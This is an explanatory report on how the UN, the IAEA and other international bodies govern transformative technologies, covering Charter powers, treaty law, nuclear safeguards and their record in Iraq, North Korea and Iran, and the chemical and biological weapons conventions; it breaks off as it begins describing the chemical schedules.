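# The role of the United Nations and other international organisations in steering transformative technologies

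## What international organisations are and what powers they have

An international organisation is a body that governments set up through an agreement. Its members are states, and it usually has a permanent staff, called the secretariat. The United Nations (UN) is the best known. There are a few hundred others, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Cotton Advisory Committee.

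Governments have several reasons to want an international organisation when a new technology crosses borders. They may hope to limit a danger that no country can keep out alone, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. They may want a share in a benefit that others control, such as reactors and medical isotopes in the 1950s. Or they may need common rules, so that the crew of an airliner from Lagos can understand the control tower in Frankfurt. These aims can conflict. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, helps countries to use nuclear technology and also inspects them for signs of misuse.

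"Transformative technology" has no legal definition. Here it means a technology that changes what many countries can do, or what can happen to them, whether or not they helped develop it. Nuclear fission and artificial intelligence qualify. So do the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, although governments did not treat them as a diplomatic issue until the 1970s.

### How the UN is put together

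The United Nations Charter, a treaty signed in 1945, creates six principal organs. The General Assembly is the only one in which every member state sits, and each has one vote. It may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, including disarmament, which Article 11 mentions by name, but on nearly all of these matters it can only make recommendations. Even if 150 states vote for a resolution on nuclear weapons, it does not legally bind them. The main exception is the UN's budget. The Assembly approves it and decides how much each member must pay, and a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create new bodies without a new treaty, as it did in 2025 when it set up a scientific panel on AI.

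The Security Council can bind all UN members, who agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), it can order sanctions, including a cut in trade or in "postal, telegraphic, radio" links (Article 41), and in the last resort it can authorise force (Article 42). In 2004 it applied this power directly to technology through Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, even if the state never joined the treaties on those weapons. Article 26 also makes the Council responsible for planning a whole system for regulating armaments, but this article has not been put into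 practice.

A Security Council decision that is not procedural needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. By long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision. A draft can therefore fail because it is vetoed or because it gets too few votes, and both happened in one meeting on 30 October 2026. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara's future. A Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there then got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so it failed without the United States needing to use its veto. The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

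A veto can thus end existing measures as well as block new ones, since many of the Council's creations need regular renewal. The sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme show how much a veto's effect depends on the drafting of the resolution. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, a complaint by a party to the deal would bring back the old sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned. However, the panel of experts that was to monitor them had a one-year mandate that needed an ordinary vote to continue. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*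 (2026). The sanctions remain in force without UN experts to report on who breaks them. A Russian veto had ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly's president conceded at the debate on the Iran vote that the procedure "cannot substitute" for action by the Council. A debate may make a veto more embarrassing, but it doesn't change the result. Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, would have to ratify. The members have enlarged the Council only once, from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965.

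The secretariat works for all of these organs. It is headed by the Secretary-General, whom the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can veto a candidate. Article 100 forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that may threaten international peace. Columbia SIPA's *On the Agency and Pathology of International Organizations* interprets this article, together with the secretariat's rank as a principal organ, as a right to speak truth to power. The right allows the Secretary-General to raise a matter, but the Council decides what to do about it.

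The UN's specialised agencies do much of its work on technology. These include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture, and the WHO. Each has its own founding treaty, members, budget and head, and the UN can coordinate them only by agreement and recommendation. Other bodies, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, are outside the UN but may have a working agreement with it. Questions about what "the UN" can do about a technology are therefore usually about several organisations, each with powers set by its own treaty.

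### The levers

Article 62 of the United Nations Charter allows the Economic and Social Council, a principal UN organ made up of 54 elected states, to make studies, issue recommendations, prepare draft treaties and call conferences. Other bodies have stronger powers under separate treaties.

| Lever | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Brings governments together with an agenda and a timetable | The UN hosts the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva |
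| Scientific assessment | Appoints experts to review existing research for governments | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports on what is known about warming |
| Soft law | Drafts principles that states endorse without a legal duty | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| Technical standards | Settles specifications so that systems work across borders | The ITU assigns telephone country codes |
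| Treaties | Hosts the negotiation of binding rules and then looks after them | The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Verification | Checks by reports, measurements or inspections whether states keep their promises | IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material |
| Money and technical help | Pays for or teaches what a state could not manage alone | The Montreal Protocol's fund helps factories in developing countries to change chemicals |
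| Running a facility | Builds and operates the technology itself | CERN, near Geneva, runs particle accelerators for its member states |

A voluntary standard can have more effect than a treaty with no inspectors or funding, so the table does not rank powers from weak to strong. Most ITU standards are formally voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores them may find that its equipment cannot connect to other equipment. CERN is a rare arrangement, and its founding convention made it easier to accept by ruling out military work and requiring the laboratory to publish its results. Countries would find it much harder to share a facility whose work had to be kept secret.

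Governments turn to soft law first when dealing with a new technology. It is quick because no parliament has to ratify it, and a reluctant state can accept a principle that it would refuse as an obligation. But a state can also ignore the principle without breaking any law. Soft law sometimes becomes binding later. In the late 1980s the UN's environment programme and its food and agriculture organisation ran a voluntary scheme under which exporters of certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides sought the importing country's consent first. After trying the scheme for some years, governments turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998.

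Much of this drafting happens under a consensus rule, which means the chair treats a text as adopted if no participating state objects. Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but the rule also gives every participating state something close to a veto. In 1996 India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that works by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Adopting a treaty text by vote does not oblige the states that objected to join the treaty.

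### How a treaty comes to bind

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for making treaties. Governments signed it in 1969 and it took effect in January 1980, which gives some idea of how long treaties usually take to come into force.

States first negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it. Adoption, as DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines it, fixes the treaty's form and content. It does not yet bind any state. States then sign the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, where a treaty requires ratification, a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty will require. A state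 that never signed can usually still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty may not take effect. Its text sets the condition for entry into force, commonly a number of ratifications, and a demanding condition can keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty listed 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify. The United States signed on the first day but has never ratified, and India has not signed, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. The negotiators chose to wait for the countries that mattered most rather than let the treaty start soon without them.

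States can also leave. Most treaties have an exit clause with a period of notice. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the IPCC, the UN climate convention, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the rules on treaties, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". This definition is necessary because several of the 31 are offices or departments of the UN secretariat, which have no membership for a state to give up.

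A state has only the legal duties it has accepted, with two exceptions. The first is a binding decision of the Security Council, though the state accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN. Under Article 103 of the Charter, the duty to carry out such a decision overrides duties under any other treaty. The second is customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it. Much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties records customary law, so those parts bind even countries that never ratified it, such as the United States. A state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming can exempt itself. Customary law also usually takes years to form, so it is unlikely to help much with a technology that changes every few months.

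### Where companies fit

None of these rules binds companies directly, because companies are not members of the UN and cannot ratify treaties. A treaty obliges a state, which then binds firms through laws or licences. This process is fairly short where the government owns the technology, as governments owned most of the early nuclear plants. It is longer for AI, where private firms build the most capable systems and know far more about them than most ministries do. If the country where a firm is based stays out of a treaty, the treaty does not oblige that country to regulate the firm.

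Organisations have found partial ways round this. The ITU lets companies join its technical work as paying members without a vote, and the Economic and Social Council can consult non-governmental organisations. Participants in both arrangements are heard but take on no duties under international law. Companies may also gain influence over the rules, since a secretariat without its own engineers has to ask others how the technology works.

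### Instruments or actors

Scholars have argued for decades about whether international institutions matter in their own right. Sceptics hold that these institutions reflect the power of their strongest members and have little effect of their own, a view the political scientist John Mearsheimer put most bluntly in the 1990s. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why, in that case, major states spend resources on expanding them. By their account, Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers were blinded by an ideology hostile to realism. This answer fits poorly with a theory that otherwise assumes states pursue their interests rationally.

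Yet Keohane and Martin still saw institutions mainly as something that states use. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore complained that both camps treated these bodies as empty shells. They argued that a secretariat has authority from two sources that its member states do not fully control. One is the respect that modern societies give to impersonal rules, so an official who is "just applying the rules" is hard to argue with. The other is expertise and information. Both work best when the organisation looks neutral and technical, as though it were exercising no power.

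A secretariat can use such authority to classify, to fix the meaning of words, and to spread norms from one country to another. The UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee affects who gets protection, and its officials came to see refugees as powerless people whom they need not consult about being sent home. For decades the World Bank's economists shaped what governments understood by "development", with an influence well beyond the Bank's share of aid money. Barnett and Finnemore did not think such influence was always good. The same attachment to rules that gives a bureaucracy its authority can lead its staff to follow the rules at the expense of the mission, and states often fail to shut down an organisation that performs badly.

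Their examples come mostly from aid and refugee work, where the people affected are weak and know less than the organisation does. With an advanced technology, the organisation may well be the weaker and less informed party. Later research supports the general claim more than any precise version of it. Eckhard and Ege reviewed 83 books and articles in 2016 and found broad agreement that international officials influence policy, to a degree that varies with the political salience and scope of the decision. Scholars still dispute how much influence officials have and under what conditions, as *Means of bureaucratic influence* (Bauer, 2024) acknowledges. Ege (2022) found them divided even on how to measure it.

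The Iran vote of September 2026 partly supports each side. As the sceptics would expect, the member states prevailed. The Secretary-General had proposed experts for the panel a year earlier, and the Council never approved them. But Keohane and Martin's question applies here too. If expert reports had no effect, it is hard to see why two permanent members would use their vetoes to prevent them. Russia gave a legal explanation, the Associated Press reported. It regards the return of the sanctions as unlawful, and so believes the panel has no basis. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, offered a different explanation, that the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners.

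## Nuclear energy and the inspectors of the IAEA

A country that can make fuel for a nuclear power station has much of what it needs to make the explosive for a bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to about 4% for power stations, and the same kind of plant can raise it to about 90% for weapons. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. Since 1945 governments have argued over who may run such plants and who should check them.

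### The plan for international ownership

In November 1945 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, agreed with Britain and Canada to seek international control through the UN. In Moscow that December the Soviet Union accepted a UN Atomic Energy Commission, provided that it answered to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out that this condition was important because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most of the General Assembly sided with Washington.

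Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired a committee to decide what to propose. The committee gave the question to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and they largely followed the physicist among them, Robert Oppenheimer. They first tried to design a system of inspection but gave up. They argued, in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that even a reactor run legally for power makes plutonium. Only good faith and visiting inspectors would keep that plutonium out of bombs, and rival countries would have every reason to cheat and suspect each other of cheating.

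The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, to carry out the dangerous activities. It would own the uranium and run the plants that could produce bomb material. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. The authority would also do its own research, because the consultants thought an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. The same concern appears in today's proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

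President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he asked that offences such as seizing one of the authority's plants be punished swiftly, with no veto to protect the offender. He reasoned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once the system of control was working.

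Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons by treaty and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused any change to the veto. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreign officials while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet sequence would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that other countries were not arming.

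Soviet records suggest that Stalin would not have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov and Stalin then added a call for international inspection, placed within the Security Council. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The veto clause gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse but probably did not decide the matter. The Americans never considered concessions on the main proposal.

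At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### The bargain that replaced it

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, Atoms for Peace, to the General Assembly. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would supply it to others for medicine, farming and electricity. This agency, the IAEA, opened in Vienna in 1957, with inspection as its second task. It supplied little fuel because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly.

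The IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts. Over the next seven years the agency extended them to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories, but they still applied only to items named in an agreement. A country could therefore have one reactor under inspection and another that was not inspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended IAEA safeguards to whole countries. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith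 towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if it considers that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. India has long called it discriminatory, and the text supports the complaint, since it sets no timetable for disarmament and does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each of the five has voluntarily offered some civilian plants for IAEA inspection, partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The treaty leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and relies on inspection, an arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had thought unworkable.

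### How safeguards work

A country that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and sends the agency the design of each plant, which inspectors compare with the actual building. Since 1992 the agency has asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant.

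Inspectors then audit the accounts. Nuclear Engineering International describes how they count fuel assemblies and containers, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the operator's records. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an operator could cheat by falsifying the records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the days of the inspection.

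The agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection, and a camera records movements in a storage hall. These devices preserve "continuity of knowledge", so inspectors need not measure all the nuclear material again at each visit. If that continuity is broken, inspectors have to re-establish how much material there is and where it is.

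IAEA inspectors use environmental sampling to look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran had said it had not made. Iran said the uranium came from imported second-hand equipment. Later analysis largely supported this explanation, but the finding also revealed that Iran had a foreign supplier.

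The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1997, gives inspectors more information to compare. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines, on research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples there. The IAEA can conclude that *all* nuclear material in a state, declared or not, is in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements that year and 137 of them also had the protocol, but the agency drew that conclusion for only 75.

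The protocol is voluntary, and some states have not adopted it. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia allows inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Such inspections would do little to help the IAEA find undeclared sites.

If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states can decide by majority, without a veto. The Board can demand that the state remedy the breach, and can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA's own penalties are limited to cutting off its help and suspending a state's membership rights.

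### What accounting can detect

The IAEA decides how thoroughly to inspect by using the "significant quantity" as its measure of how much missing material would matter. This is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235). Critics argue that a skilled designer needs much less.

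The other number is the glossary's estimate of how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. Inspectors schedule their visits based on this estimate.

| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
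| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3 to 12 months | One year |

In the first two rows, the bomb parts could be ready before the next inspection. An advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, and the agency accepted them as guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. An older IAEA glossary defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, while the current one refers only to an estimate of the time available.

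At the end of an accounting period, the books of a plant give its "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the formula would give zero unless someone had taken material. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg left. The formula gives 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. But plutonium dissolved in acid or stuck in pipes is hard to measure, and an error of 1% is realistic for this kind of plant. On 8,000 kg, that is an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the missing 10 kg could be a bomb's worth of stolen plutonium or just measurement error.

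If the 80 kg uncertainty is one standard deviation, a loss must be about 3.3 times as large for inspectors to detect it 95 times out of 100 while raising a false alarm only 5 times out of 100. That is some 260 kg, or more than thirty significant quantities.

If the plant closes its books every month, it handles about 670 kg in each period, the uncertainty falls to about 7 kg, and inspectors could reliably notice a sudden loss of about 22 kg. But a thief who took 700 grams a month would still have a significant quantity within the year. If a scale always reads slightly low, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out.

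A plant's accounts can show plutonium missing even when none has been stolen. In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged that the accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg of plutonium short after a quarter of a century of operation. Recalculation later reduced the gap to 59 kg. The problem rarely arises at ordinary power stations, because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies. Accounting alone is not enough at plants that handle powders and liquids, so the IAEA also uses seals, cameras, its own measuring instruments and, at the largest plants, inspectors who are almost always present.

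### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, some of the secret weapons work went on in other buildings there. After the war the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was photographing trucks loaded with calutrons, giant magnets that separate uranium isotopes. The inspectors uncovered a programme that had cost billions of dollars. Comprehensive safeguards agreements had always legally covered undeclared material, but in practice the agency had checked what states chose to show it. The discovery in Iraq prompted the reforms that led to the Additional Protocol.

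The inspectors faced a second test in Iraq when they returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies nevertheless invaded within two weeks. American search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding.

South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government cooperates. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Inspectors used years of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant should have produced, then compared this with what they found in storage. They also interviewed staff and, with the government's permission, visited undeclared sites. The figures had the same kind of uncertainties as the Tokai accounts, but the agency found no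 sign that the declaration was incomplete.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all at one time. Plutonium slowly produces americium at a known rate, so the ratio of americium to plutonium shows when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the agency demanded to see them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Under a deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002. It then expelled the inspectors, declared its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

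Detection worked in this case, but the response failed because China would not support strong pressure in 1993 and nobody wanted a war on the Korean peninsula. The withdrawal clause also let North Korea learn and build as a member before it left. Inspectors went back briefly but have had no access since 2009, so the agency has to follow the country's nuclear work from outside. According to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026), the country is now enlarging its enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

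### Iran

An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, in 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and referred it the next year to the Security Council, which then imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. It also gave inspectors access to centrifuge workshops and uranium mills, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb.

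The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from it in 2018, arguing that the limits were temporary and did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and was enriching uranium to 60% by April of that year.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3. That day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The inspectors have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency still did not know its exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its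 report says* (2026).

The larger worry is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that Iran held when the attacks began. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches the warning by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it has made none since June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, but they also left the inspectors without current knowledge of the material those plants had made.

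Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites gradually. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and this war also hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

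That month, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that what inspectors learn must stay confidential. Its concern about confidentiality has some basis, because an attacker could use a list of the uranium's locations to choose targets. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access.

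A settlement looks distant. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June that gave the two sides until 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the deadline. In early December Iran's foreign minister said the country was ready to talk if it saw sincere intent, but was also ready for war. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that another senior official has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad. The UN sanctions that returned in 2025 remain in place, but there are still no expert monitors for them.

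### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today: the five that the NPT recognises, three that never joined, and North Korea. Supporters of the treaty often credit it with the difference, but countries that did not want the bomb were the most likely to sign, so the small number of members with the bomb proves little by itself about the treaty's effect.

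American alliances partly explain why more countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection instead. South Korea and Taiwan started working towards a bomb, and the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw support. But Britain and France built bombs as American allies, while Sweden, which had no formal security guarantee, dropped a serious weapons project and joined the NPT.

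Export controls slowed other countries down. After India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and on what conditions. The controls had serious gaps, which allowed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years. The controls also depend on the IAEA, because a central condition of sale is that the buyer accepts its safeguards.

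The inspectors' record is uneven. They missed Iraq's programme before 1991 and Libya's before 2003, and they learned of a reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it in 2007. But there is no known case of a state building a bomb from declared material while inspectors had access to it. A government that wants a bomb has to either build a second, secret supply chain, which takes longer and gives foreign intelligence services more to find, or expel the inspectors, which alerts other governments.

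In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that willing states join the treaty first, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. So few states have tried to acquire these weapons that no statistical method can cleanly separate the treaty's effect from that of the alliances and export controls that developed alongside it. The cases suggest that the treaty and its inspectors helped most where a government was undecided, or where a powerful ally could act on the inspectors' findings. They helped much less where a government was prepared to accept isolation.

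The attacks on Iran may weaken this effect. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of the war's "detrimental effect on the nuclear safeguards regime" (IAEA, 2026). Other governments can see that Iran was bombed after admitting inspectors for years, while North Korea expelled them, built a bomb and was not attacked. Iran has so far not left the safeguards system, as North Korea did. In November it told the agency that it was still committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

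## Chemical and biological weapons, banned with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons for every member, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Members keep the underlying technology because civilian life depends on it. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes, and plastics factories use phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. Diplomats call such materials and equipment "dual-use".

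The chemical treaty has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the biological treaty has a small support unit within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| States parties | 189 | 193 |
| Staff | About five | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $2 million | €83 million |
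| Routine inspections | None | About 240 industrial sites in a normal year |
| If one member suspects another | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, or an inspection at short notice |

### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, whose military value his advisers doubted. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks on chemical weapons had stalled. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and Western governments accepted a treaty without inspectors, partly because they thought a country that cheated would gain little.

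Article I of the treaty bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but a stock far larger than that work could require is illegal. Because the treaty has no list of banned organisms, it also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. Guthrie (2025), who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, notes that many analysts credit this drafting for the ban's long life. The drawback is that an inspector would have to judge the purpose of a culture, which is much harder than identifying the organism.

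Members also promise to file yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, and 113 did so in 2024. Nobody checks the declarations, and Guthrie reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail to show whether a country is complying.

A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

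The most serious known violation began soon after the treaty opened for signature. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, and at least 64 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials doubted this, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site.

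The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American scientists who then visited Sverdlovsk found that most victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on a single day. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the visits soon stopped, and foreign inspectors have never seen the main Russian military laboratories.

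### How the chemical inspectors work

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a general-purpose ban. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds an amount suited to that purpose. The convention's negotiators then added three lists, called schedules, so that companies would know what to report.

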